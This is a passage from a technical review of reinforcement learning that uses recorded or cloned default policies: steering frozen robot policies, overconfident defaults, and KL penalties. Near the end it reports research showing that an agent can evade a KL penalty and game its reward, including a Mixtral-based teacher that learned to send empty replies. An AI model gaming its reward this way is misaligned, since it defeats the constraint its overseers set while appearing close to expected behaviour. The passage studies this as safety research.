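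The first factor is the density of the corresponding code under a standard bell curve. The second corrects for how f stretches and squeezes the space. Training maximises the product of the two over the recordings. The resulting map assigns large regions of codes to common actions and small regions to rare ones.

The recordings came from hand-written controllers with some randomness. Singh and colleagues kept only successful attempts at grasping or rearranging objects, 50,000 in total. They then trained agents on tasks with new objects. Parrot learned most tasks much faster than the other methods. One of the other methods used a decoder similar to OPAL's, but for single actions and without the invertible map. It explored about as well as Parrot at first, but stopped improving much earlier. The researchers attribute the difference to Parrot's control over all actions.

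Singh and colleagues also tested whether using the learned prior only for exploration was enough. The agent learned an ordinary policy over actions, while the prior chose most of the actions during data collection. This version made progress on most tasks but learned more slowly than Parrot, and sometimes unstably. They suspect that the learning algorithm worked poorly because the data came from a policy so different from the one it was training.

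An agent may fail to find an action even when it is able to produce it. When Singh and colleagues trained the prior only on grasping data, agents almost always failed at pick-and-place tasks, which require opening the gripper to release the object. The grasping data contained no examples of this action. A prior trained on pick-and-place data worked well for grasping, since that data included all the actions grasping needs.

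Suppose, for example, that the recorded gripper command in some state is always near −1 (closed), with a standard deviation of 0.1, and opening the gripper requires +1. If the map only shifts and scales the code, then a code of 0 gives −1 and a code of 20 gives +1, but a code drawn from a standard normal distribution is practically never 20. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that invertibility makes every action possible in theory, but that an action absent from the data can become very improbable.

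### Steering a frozen robot policy

Many current robot policies are *diffusion policies*, behavioural clones that turn a vector of random noise, w, into an action by removing noise in several steps. They learn this from recorded actions with noise added. Unlike a single bell curve, such a policy can give high probability to reaching for the kettle and to reaching for the microwave without also favouring the space between them. *Flow-matching* policies work in a similar way. If the steps add no randomness, as is common in robotics, the same state and noise always give the same action, so the policy is a decoder and w is its code.

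*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSRL, which leaves the robot policy unchanged and trains a small second policy to choose w, the noise that the robot policy takes as input. DSRL only needs to feed in noise and read off the action, so it doesn't need access to the robot policy's weights.

The main version of DSRL uses two critics. One estimates the value of real actions, so it can learn from ordinary recordings. The other estimates the value of noise vectors. It learns by drawing noise at random, running the frozen policy and copying the first critic's value for the resulting action. Many noise vectors often lead to almost the same action, so the agent can estimate the value of noise it has never tried. On one simulated task, this halved the experience the agent needed.

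DSRL also limits each number in w, usually to a maximum size between 1 and 3 for agents that learn by acting. Larger numbers were rare in the frozen policy's training, so its output for them may be unreliable. In a simulated task of moving a can, w has 28 numbers, each limited to ±1.5. Only about 2% of the noise vectors that the policy would normally receive meet all 28 limits. The agent still learned the task almost perfectly, probably because many vectors produce similar movements.

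On a real robot arm, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on ten human demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice episodes with DSRL. An established method, which learned an ordinary policy from the same demonstrations and its own practice, succeeded in none, even with human corrections.

They also steered π0, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters. (The name is unrelated to the use of π0 as a symbol for a default policy.) Its success rate at turning on a toaster rose from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20 after 80 episodes.

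Unlike Parrot, DSRL does not guarantee that every action has a code. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen policy determines what the agent can explore, and that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few options. They also cannot tell in advance how much a given policy can improve.

The success rate of the frozen policy is a poor guide to how well steering will work. In offline experiments, a frozen policy cloned from undirected recordings never completed a task with several objects, while the steered version completed it 88% of the time. The frozen policy could evidently produce the necessary movements but didn't combine them in the right order. Steering made no difference on a button puzzle, where success stayed at 0%.

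### One noise vector for every state

In DSRL, the chosen noise depends on the state. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) instead search for a single noise vector and feed it to the frozen policy at every decision. The simplest version trains no new network. It draws vectors at random, runs the policy a few times with each and keeps the one with the highest average reward.

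The best vector outperformed fresh random noise on 46 of 51 simulated and real tasks. On the can task, the success rate rose from 42.8% to 95.0%. After a search of 150 attempts that took about half an hour, a real robot arm picked up a block in 98% of 50 test attempts, up from 80%. The search also found a vector with which the arm succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts.

The arm still reacts to the block's position even though w never changes, because the frozen policy determines the action in each state. The search only chooses w, once for the whole task.

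Patil and colleagues don't have a theory of why a constant noise vector works so well. One plausible reason is that it keeps the policy on one course, whereas drawing new noise at every decision may send it toward the kettle at one moment and the microwave at the next. On one task where the noise vector has 1,600 numbers, more than half of 200 random constant vectors did better than fresh noise, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

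Another experiment shows that a frozen policy can generalise beyond its training data. A robot had to get past three rows of obstacles, and the demonstrations covered only some of the possible routes. Of 300 constant noise vectors, a few led the robot along a route that the demonstrations didn't support. The search could exploit this generalisation, but Patil and colleagues state that their method can only bring out behaviour that the frozen policy can already produce.

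### Following the gradient through the policy

DSRL's second critic can have accurate values and still give the agent the wrong direction for adjusting the noise. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (Im, Kolobov and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a two-dimensional example, where small errors near sharp boundaries change the direction in which the value appears to rise. The paper's method, LPS, has no critic for noise. Its generative policy turns noise into an action in a single step, so the agent can calculate how a small change in the noise would affect the action and, in turn, the action's value.

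LPS trains the generative policy alongside the agent, so the policy isn't strictly frozen. But it learns only by cloning the recordings, so the reward never affects it.

LPS restricts the length of the noise vector instead of its individual numbers. A random vector of d standard normal values nearly always has a length close to √d. On the real robot, LPS chooses noise for five actions of seven numbers each, so d is 35 and the typical length is about 5.9. LPS rescales the agent's noise to length √d and trains the generative policy on noise of the same length. The agent can then choose any direction for the noise vector without leaving the region where the policy has been trained.

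This restriction was essential. Success rates on five groups of simulated tasks were between 27% and 100% with it, but between 0% and 14% without it, when the agent kept increasing the length of the noise. If nothing limits the codes an agent can choose, it may move to codes for which the learned decoder's output no longer resembles the data and the critic wrongly assigns that output a high value.

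Im and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of four real tasks, including plugging in a light bulb, and trained all the agents offline. Across 80 test attempts, LPS succeeded 45 times, DSRL 28 times and a flow-matching clone 25 times. The clones had learned the demonstrators' pauses, and they sometimes froze or repeated a movement. LPS did this less often because it could select more decisive movements from the same recordings.

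Im and colleagues also tested a rebuilt DSRL on the button puzzle that the original had failed to solve. Their version had a policy that outputs five actions at a time, limited the noise to the same fixed length and used a simpler reward. Both this version and LPS solved the puzzle every time. The recordings evidently contained the necessary movements, so a failure of steering doesn't by itself show that the data lacked them.

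LPS can't recover behaviour that the generative policy failed to learn from the data. Im and colleagues add that the fixed length may rule out behaviour far from the demonstrations.

### Hard and soft restrictions

Restricting codes affects an agent differently from a KL penalty, even if both come from the same recordings. In the kettle example, lifting earns 1.0, pushing earns 1.5, and the default lifts 90% of the time. Suppose a frozen policy receives one noise number w and lifts if w is below 1.28 but pushes otherwise. If w is drawn from a standard normal distribution, it exceeds 1.28 about 10% of the time, so the policy behaves like the default.

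A steering agent can learn to output 1.4 every time, so that it always pushes and earns 1.5. With a KL penalty at α = 0.5, the best policy still lifts the kettle 77% of the time and earns 1.12 on average. The steering agent is not penalized for choosing a code that random noise would rarely produce, so once it finds such a code, it can use it every time.

Suppose that w can't exceed 1. Pushing then becomes impossible, however large its reward, even though people did it 10% of the time. A KL penalty is a soft restriction, because the penalty for an action rises gradually as the default's probability for it falls. A limited set of codes is a hard restriction, because it rules out every action outside the limit while allowing any action inside it without penalty.

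Parrot is in between, since it rules nothing out, but an action that is missing from the data may be so hard to find that the agent never learns about it. OPAL's online agent combines both kinds of restriction because it acts through a fixed decoder and is penalised for choosing unlikely codes.

A practical advantage of a hard restriction is that it has no penalty weight to tune. Im and colleagues compared LPS with an offline method that penalises the distance between the agent's actions and those of a cloned policy. That method worked well only in a narrow range of penalty weights, and the best weight varied between tasks. Finding it on a real robot would take many trials, some of them risky. LPS has no such penalty, so the researchers varied the weight of its cloning loss instead, and its success rate stayed stable over a wide range. But LPS still needs a suitable limit on the noise, and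 Wagenmaker and colleagues tuned DSRL's limit separately for each offline task.

### Adding corrections to a frozen policy

Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, use a soft restriction around a frozen policy. Their method, DICE-RL, draws the noise z at random and adds a learned correction to the policy's output:

a = f(s,z) + g(s,z),

where f is the frozen policy and g is a small network. Training raises the estimated value of a minus β · ‖g(s,z)‖², so larger corrections incur a larger penalty. This is a KL penalty in another form. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, whose centres differ by g, the KL divergence is ‖g‖²/(2σ²). The penalty therefore equals α times the divergence, with α = 2σ²β.

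The correction can make the robot do things the frozen policy cannot. In the gripper example, a correction of 2 would change a command of −1 into +1, at a penalty of 4β. No choice of noise would achieve this if the frozen policy always output commands near −1. Sun and Song likewise distinguish methods that only steer a policy, which remain limited by its failures, from corrections, which can go beyond them where needed.

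DICE-RL drops the penalty for departing from the default only in states where the agent has evidence that the correction helps. The critic must rate the corrected action at least as highly as the original one, and its estimate must be slightly below the return the robot actually obtained from that state. The second condition guards against overoptimistic estimates, which would otherwise switch off the penalty for bad actions.

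When the robot acts, it draws several noise vectors, corrects the action the frozen policy produces from each, and carries out the corrected action with the highest estimated value. Sun and Song say the method contracts the policy's distribution around successful behaviour. In the main simulated tasks, they started from policies trained on only 20 to 50 demonstrations. They report stable, efficient improvement on these tasks and on a belt-assembly task with a real robot.

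They still want exploration to stay mostly within the frozen policy's support, and they recommend a starting policy that already covers workable solutions, even if it executes them imprecisely. A small correction can fix a grasp that is slightly off. But a robot whose policy has never opened its gripper would first have to find a large correction by chance at the right moment, and the penalty, while it applies, keeps corrections small.

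## What the default says in states the data did not cover

An agent relies on its default most in states where it has little experience of its own, and often the recordings don't include those states either. The default still outputs a distribution over actions there, and the agent is still penalised for departing from it, but no recorded behaviour supports that distribution. The caveat about Parrot concerned actions missing from the data, whereas here the whole state is missing.

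Behavioural cloning does not constrain what the policy does in states the data did not cover. The policy's behaviour there depends on the network, and training does not ensure that it will avoid unusual actions.

### How networks extrapolate

Many networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) reviews earlier findings that such a network extends its outermost piece indefinitely and can be extremely confident far from its data. Suppose the recordings only show the arm within 10 cm of the kettle, and people move the arm at a speed of 0.1 for every centimetre between them. A clone that has learned this rule would output a speed of 4 at 40 cm, four times the fastest recorded speed.

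In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that when networks took large inputs, such as images, their predictions instead moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single answer a network could give if it ignored its input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms largely determined the output. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text, though not for inputs designed to fool the network.

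For a cloned policy, the best constant answer is a bell curve with the mean and variance of all the recorded actions, similar to the default with no input that Galashov and colleagues tested. This answer isn't necessarily cautious. If people mostly moved the arm forwards, it would favour moving forwards even when something is in the way. Kang and colleagues made their classifiers cautious by adding an option to abstain, which ordinary cloning lacks, and a large penalty for wrong answers, so that abstaining became the best constant answer.

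### How a cloned bell curve becomes overconfident

In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022, first presented in 2021), Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied defaults cloned from a few expert demonstrations. Their cloned network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over actions. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance was small along the demonstrated paths and fell to almost zero away from them, so the clone was most confident where it had no data. The variance in those states kept shrinking as training continued. Rudner and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which pushes the network to use its limited capacity to fit the demonstrations.

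In Kang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the predicted variance rose on unfamiliar images, so the collapse isn't a general property of neural networks. But in several environments it did occur in the kind of policy that engineers commonly use as a default.

The effect on the penalty follows from the KL divergence between two bell curves. If the agent's has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the default's has μ0 and σ0, then

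KL(π ‖ π0) = log(σ0/σ) + [ σ² + (μ − μ0)² ] / (2σ0²) − 1/2.

As σ0 shrinks, the logarithm falls slowly while the fraction grows in proportion to 1/σ0². The slope of the divergence with respect to the agent's mean, (μ − μ0)/σ0², grows just as fast. Suppose that in an unfamiliar state the default's mean is 0.5 from the agent's, and the agent's standard deviation is 0.1.

| Default's variance σ0² | KL divergence | Slope |
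|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 25.2 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 128.3 | 500 |

At α = 0.1, a variance of 0.001 makes the penalty 12.8 for a single step, in a task where the only reward may be 1. The agent can hardly move away from the default's mean. If the value of an action rises by 1 for each unit the mean moves, the best penalised policy moves the mean by σ0²/α. This shift is 0.1 when the variance is 0.01 and 0.01 when the variance is 0.001.

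The slope also affects training, because the learning algorithm changes the policy in steps proportional to the slope. A step size that works well at a slope of 5 can overshoot badly at 500. Rudner and colleagues prove that the policy's gradient grows without limit as the default's variance goes to zero. They find the same problem in the critic, whose value estimates include later penalties.

### Changing only the variance

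Rudner and colleagues tested the effect on learning in simulated walking tasks. They used a default whose fixed mean achieves 60% of the best possible performance, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance went down, the penalties and gradients grew enormously, training became unstable, and returns collapsed or stayed low. With variances below 0.001, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

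The three defaults had the same mean, so the difference must come from the variance. But each default's variance was the same in all states, so the test shows that overconfidence is harmful in general without isolating the harm done in states without data.

The obvious fixes didn't solve the problem:

- A minimum variance keeps the penalty finite, but still pulls the agent towards a poor mean. The network defaults in the main experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01.
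- An entropy bonus during cloning widened the bell curve, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them.
- Combining several networks reduced the collapse without fully preventing it.
- A Laplace distribution has heavier tails, so its slope grows as 1/σ0 instead of 1/σ0². Agents with this default still learned nothing useful on the hand tasks.

### A default that becomes less certain away from the data

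Rudner and colleagues replaced the cloned network with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the action in a new state from the recorded actions in similar states. A function k(s,s′) defines how similar two states are. In the simplest case, with one recorded state s₁, one recorded action a₁ and no noise, the prediction for state s has

mean = k(s,s₁) · a₁ and variance = 1 − k(s,s₁)².

A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the states. The variance is then 0 at the recorded state, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Far from the data, the default becomes a wide bell curve centred on zero, which penalises most actions only mildly.

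Agents with this default outperformed the other methods on three simulated walking tasks, given 15 demonstrations of each. On the door task, they had 25 demonstrations and were rewarded only for opening the door. They reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, while AWAC, the best earlier method, needed four times as many steps. These results come from six seeds.

The researchers also tested whether the Gaussian process helped through its variance or just through a better mean. They gave several defaults the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time by itself, and varied only the variance function. With overconfident variances from neural networks, the agents reached at most 20% success and then got worse, so they did far worse than if they had just copied the mean. With the Gaussian process's variance, they reached nearly 100%.

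On one of the walking tasks, the Gaussian process worked as well with one demonstration as with 15. Its main drawback is computing time, which grows with the number of recorded steps. With 1,000 steps, a round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000 steps it took 47 seconds.

### XQCfD: the same property in a network

Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, build a similar property into a neural network. They aim for a default that matches the demonstrations in familiar states and is uniform elsewhere. Because a KL penalty towards a uniform default acts as an entropy bonus, the same KL term then keeps the agent close to the demonstrations in familiar states and encourages exploration in others.

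The network's last layer passes the output of the earlier layers through periodic functions with random, fixed frequencies. The overlap between two states' resulting features then depends, approximately, only on the distance between their outputs from the earlier layers. Before training, every state has the same wide bell curve, which the network squashes into the allowed range of actions to give a roughly uniform distribution. Training narrows the curve near the demonstrations and leaves it wide elsewhere. However, the earlier layers are learned, and if they map an unfamiliar state close to a familiar one, the network would still make a confident prediction for it.

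Unlike a Gaussian process, this network can also serve as the agent's starting policy. Many earlier agents that started from a clone soon lost its skills because their randomly initialised critics pushed them away from what they had learned. Palenicek and colleagues therefore train the critic on the demonstrations too, and use the KL penalty to keep the agent close to the clone.

XQCfD was tested on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, using ten seeds and usually 200 demonstrations. The agents lost little of the clone's skill when reinforcement learning began. On the can pick-and-place task, the best alternatives needed about a million more steps to do as well. XQCfD was also the only method that learned to stack three blocks or make coffee, though in stacking it improved on the clone by only 10%. The advantage was much smaller on two tasks where the clone succeeded 20–30%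 of the time.

Replacing the special layer with an ordinary network clearly hurt performance on 6 of the 11 tasks. Removing the KL penalty made agents lose the cloned behaviour completely on 6 tasks, but only the coffee task needed both the layer and the penalty. Some of the layer's benefit may come from easier optimisation, since it made the actor's training problem about 100 times better conditioned on the can task. Palenicek and colleagues tested only with expert demonstrations. They add that generative policies that output several actions at a time, including some of the frozen policies now used in robots, don't yet have this property.

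### States recorded only a few times

A clone can also be overconfident in states that the recordings include. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyses a clone that gives each action its recorded frequency in each state. In a state that people never reached, this clone picks its actions uniformly. After one recorded visit in which someone lifted the kettle, it always lifts the kettle there, and pushing is outside its support.

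For some tasks, when demonstrations are scarce, at least half of all possible datasets provably leave the cloned policy without an action it needs. No policy that uses only the clone's actions then comes close to the demonstrator's performance. An agent that practises only by running the clone can't fix this, however long it practises, because it never tries the missing action.

They address this by averaging over all the ways the demonstrator might plausibly behave, given the recordings. If every probability of lifting was equally plausible beforehand, one recorded lift gives lifting a probability of 2/3, and 98 lifts out of 98 give it 99%. For robots, they train a diffusion policy that spreads its actions more widely where recordings are scarce. Reinforcement learning from this policy was more efficient than from an ordinary clone, in simulation and on real robots, and the policy performed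 no worse before reinforcement learning. They use the policy as a starting point, not as the default in a KL penalty, but a penalised agent needs this spread even more because it can't take actions that the default gives zero probability.

### When the default leaves too much room

These remedies give an agent more freedom in states the data did not cover. Engineers also use KL penalties to restrict an agent, so that it doesn't exploit a faulty reward in ways that people never would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the penalty can fail at this in new situations when the default is a good imitator of people, because a good imitator gives some probability to actions it hasn't seen people take.

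Part of the problem is that an agent can be close to the imitator in KL divergence, and the people close to the imitator, while the agent is far from the people. Suppose people never throw the kettle, but the imitator gives throwing a probability of 1%. The people's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01. An agent that also throws the kettle 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the people. An agent that always throws it has a divergence from the imitator of ln 100, or about 4.6, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

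The full argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out everything that people would in fact never do, so it must give those actions some probability.
2. Reinforcement learning can find these actions and make them much more frequent.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "search for the plan with the most reward and follow it".
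4. An imitator that favours simple explanations will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. The hypotheses are programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. Every hypothesis has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some event E happens, and predicts actions that pursue the reward from then on. If E has never happened, both fit the recordings equally well, so no amount of data from before E can favour the original. If the variant is Δ bits longer, its weight stays at least 2^−Δ times the original's.

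After E, an agent can therefore pursue the reward for any number of steps with a total divergence of roughly Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 30, the total would be about 21 nats, or 0.07 nats per step over 280 steps. At α = 0.1, the total divergence would reduce the agent's score by about 2.

More recordings help very little. They raise Δ by making simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

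The total penalty stays low because the imitator conditions on the agent's earlier behaviour. The agent incurs most of the penalty when it switches behaviour, and the imitator then predicts that the new behaviour will probably continue. The kettle policy likewise diverged from its default mainly when it committed to a goal. A default that receives only the current state can't adjust to the switch, so the proof doesn't apply directly to many robot defaults.

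### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. The agent received more reward when another model scored the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the default, and the agent's total divergence from it was limited to 10 or 20 over an episode of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

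With a divergence limit of 20, the agent learned to produce empty replies. The student's replies were then empty too, and each one counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its limit at the start to establish this pattern, after which Mixtral predicted more empty replies and the divergence per token was tiny. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With a limit of 10, the agent used most of it on the same strategy but only partly succeeded.

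Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original Mixtral the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the agent limited to 20, and in 85% with the agent limited to 10. A longer conversation with the same total limit didn't weaken the effect. Empty messages became more common at a limit of 20 and stayed about as common at 10.

A divergence limit of 10 allows an agent to always do something that the default does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent strayed further from human behaviour than its divergence from Mixtral suggests.

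In the experiment, an agent steers an imitator, with only a small penalty, towards a simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. But that behaviour, silence, is simple in itself, not because it maximises reward, so Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't confirmed the third step of the argument. The conversation was also fairly ordinary, so the experiment doesn't test what happens after an unprecedented event.

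### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced an alternative, the pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one hypothesis is that people lift the kettle 90% of the time and push it 10% of the time, and another is that they always lift it. The imitator lifts it 90% of the time, never pushes it, and in the remaining 10% asks a person what to do. The paper also bounds how often the imitator needs help.

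If the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrator, so the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The probability of asking for help also goes to zero over time.

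In an unfamiliar state, the Gaussian process spreads its probability widely, which suits a simulated hand that can fail without harm. The pessimistic imitator instead withdraws probability from any action that might be out of character for the demonstrator, which suits an agent whose mistakes could be disastrous. The imitator is far from practical use. Nobody knows how to compute it efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. They add that it needs people on hand to help, and that any penalty of this kind may keep an agent from doing much better than people.

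In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Someone defended imitation by arguing that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. Someone replied that people can judge results well beyond their own abilities. For example, they could reward an AI for curing malaria even if its methods were nothing like what they would have tried.

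The commenter also suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a conversation has to look normal both token by token and in summary. The silent teacher might fail the summary check even though most of its tokens look normal. The commenter said that this would need testing, and that a penalty based on the real human policy should have the same effect automatically.

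## Does the default only speed up the search, or also decide where learning ends?

We give two copies of the kitchen robot the same task, in which lifting the kettle earns 1.0 and pushing it earns 1.5. The first robot's default was cloned from people who nearly always lifted, and the second's from people who nearly always pushed. The second robot will probably learn the task sooner. Now we remove the penalty for departing from the default and let both robots train for as long as it takes.

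The *search hypothesis* is that a default only speeds up the search. If so, both robots end up pushing the kettle, and their behaviour doesn't show which default each one had. The *endpoint hypothesis* is that a default also decides where learning ends. In that case, the robots still differ in what they do, or at least in how often they do it. Both hypotheses predict faster learning with a good default, so faster learning isn't evidence for one over the other.

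### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

Some kinds of guidance provably fit the search hypothesis. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this for *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the kettle is to the burner. The agent then receives an extra reward at each step of

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

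where s′ is the next state. Over a whole attempt, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

if the final state has a potential of zero. Everything in between cancels. The total depends only on where the attempt began, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In Murphy's football example, an agent with this kind of bonus couldn't profit from touching the ball repeatedly, because it would lose the bonus each time it moved away.

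The KL penalty doesn't cancel like this, because nothing later restores the reward the agent loses by departing from its default. More training doesn't remove this effect, so the default also affects where learning ends while a fixed penalty applies. It is harder to say what happens without a fixed penalty.

### Three ways a default can last

As long as the penalty applies, it changes which policy is best. Setting α to zero removes this effect, and further training should then move the agent towards the unpenalised optimum.

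A frozen decoder restricts what the agent can do, with or without a penalty. If no permitted code makes the robot push the kettle, more training won't help. Engineers can remove this restriction by training the decoder too, or by letting the agent add corrections to the decoder's output.

Even without a penalty or a frozen decoder, the default can still affect where learning ends, because the agent learns from the actions it tries and the default determines which actions it tries at first. Engineers can't switch this effect off afterwards and can only detect it by comparing agents that started from different defaults.

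Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, work out how path dependence arises in a policy that gives each action a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. Without a penalty, and with advantages that average to zero, a training step changes the score of action v by an average of

Δz(v) = η · π(v) · A(v),

where η is the step size and A(v) is the action's advantage over the policy's average reward. Because of the factor π(v), the score of a rare action changes slowly even if the action is excellent.

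If the robot's policy starts as a copy of its default and there is no penalty, the number of small steps it needs before it pushes the kettle half the time depends on how often the default pushes it. The formula gives about 76 times as many steps for a default that pushes 0.1% of the time as for one that pushes 10% of the time, and about 75,000 times as many for one that pushes once in a million attempts. All these robots would eventually learn to push, as the search hypothesis predicts, but the training may take too long to be practical.

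When two actions are equally good, the default affects how often the learned policy chooses each. Suppose that lifting and pushing the kettle both earn 1, dropping it earns 0, and the default gives the three actions probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the default's ratio of 5 to 1 between lifting and pushing. Without the penalty, if training starts from the default, the score for lifting initially rises five times as fast as the score for pushing, because the two actions have the same advantage but the robot lifts five times as often. By the time the probability of dropping has fallen to 1%, pushing has fallen to 3% and the ratio has grown to about 33 to 1.

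So removing the penalty can strengthen the default's influence. This calculation treats the scores as separate numbers that change by their average amounts. Real networks share weights between states and learn from random samples, so experiments are needed to find out whether the effect matters in practice.

### Skills and reused recordings

The search hypothesis has good experimental support from robots that use recordings to explore. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents ExPLORE, a method that adds the recordings to the agent's memory as if they were its own experience, instead of learning a default from them. The recordings have no rewards, so ExPLORE fills in an optimistic guess, a predicted reward plus a bonus for unfamiliarity.

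The bonus comes from the gap between the outputs of two networks, one random and fixed, the other trained to match it on the agent's own experience. The gap is small for familiar situations and large for unfamiliar ones, so a place in the offline data that the agent has never visited looks promising until the agent goes there and finds no reward. This bonus can attract the agent to places further away than an ordinary novelty bonus can, because an ordinary one covers only states the agent has already reached.

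*Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces SUPE, which uses the recordings twice. It first learns four-step skills from them with an encoder and decoder similar to OPAL's, then freezes the decoder. While the agent explores, SUPE also labels each recorded stretch with a skill code and an optimistic reward, and treats it as a past decision.

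Wilcoxson and colleagues tested SUPE on 42 tasks with sparse rewards. In 22, an ant or a humanoid had to cross a maze, sometimes using camera images. In two, an ant dribbled a football. In the other 18, a robot arm worked in a kitchen, moved cubes, or operated a drawer and a window with locks.

The comparisons separate the effect of the skills from that of the reused recordings. The table shows the average number of steps before an ant first reached the goal, over 12 maze goals with eight seeds each. Runs that never reached the goal count as 300,000 steps.

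| What the agent chooses | Without reused recordings | With reused recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 190,000 | 46,000 (ExPLORE) |
| Frozen skills | 80,000 | 25,000 (SUPE) |

Skills and reused recordings each shortened the search, and combining them shortened it most. The experiment measured when agents first reached the goal, so these agents must have explored better, not just learned more from success. Reusing the recordings helped more than having skills in the mazes, but skills were necessary where the body was harder to control. ExPLORE achieved little outside the easier ant mazes and the single-cube tasks, and only SUPE ever succeeded in the larger humanoid mazes.

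Wilcoxson and colleagues also removed some of the recordings for a large ant maze. SUPE reached the same final success rate with only 5% of them. It also reached that rate when they removed every recorded step near the goal, though it learned more slowly. These results match the search hypothesis, which predicts that the data affect the speed of learning but not the final result.

When the recordings showed an ant moving in random directions, however, every agent that used frozen skills failed completely, while ExPLORE's performance declined more gradually as the recordings got worse. The skills learned from the random movements were probably useless, and no choice of codes could make up for that. A frozen decoder can therefore determine where learning ends even when it is meant only to help the agent explore.

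Skill length may involve a similar trade-off. For one goal in the large maze, agents with two-step skills explored more slowly at first than agents with four-step skills, but performed better in the end. On most other tasks, four-step skills worked better.

A version of SUPE with a KL penalty towards the skill prior learned no faster at first and ended with lower success in all three ant mazes. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have prevented further improvement. But this version also lacked SUPE's entropy bonus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. In the kitchen, the penalty made training unstable because the prior's standard deviation was tiny in some states, much like the overconfident defaults that Rudner and colleagues studied.

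SPiRL's agents, by contrast, learned much more slowly without their penalty. A novelty bonus and reused recordings already guide SUPE, so it may need a prior less. A default can also help in ways other than exploration, since OPAL's primitives improved agents that didn't explore at all.

### A language model as a default

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve the model at a task. The original, or *base*, model can be the default in a KL penalty, or only the starting point for this training.

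The base model clearly helps the search, since a model that picked tokens at random would almost never write a correct solution to a maths problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the base model should also influence the result. They treat a whole response as one action, so the best penalised policy is again a posterior, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

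Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the responses with the highest reward. If there is just one, the model writes it every time. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. This policy would still be the best even if the model had tried every possible response and the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. They argue that people usually want a language model to keep its variety, which makes the penalty part of the goal.

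On this view, training is only one way to reach the posterior. For example, if the only requirement is that the model never swears, one can generate responses from the base model and discard any that contain swear words. The remaining responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is little help in choosing α. It also doesn't explain why reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training.

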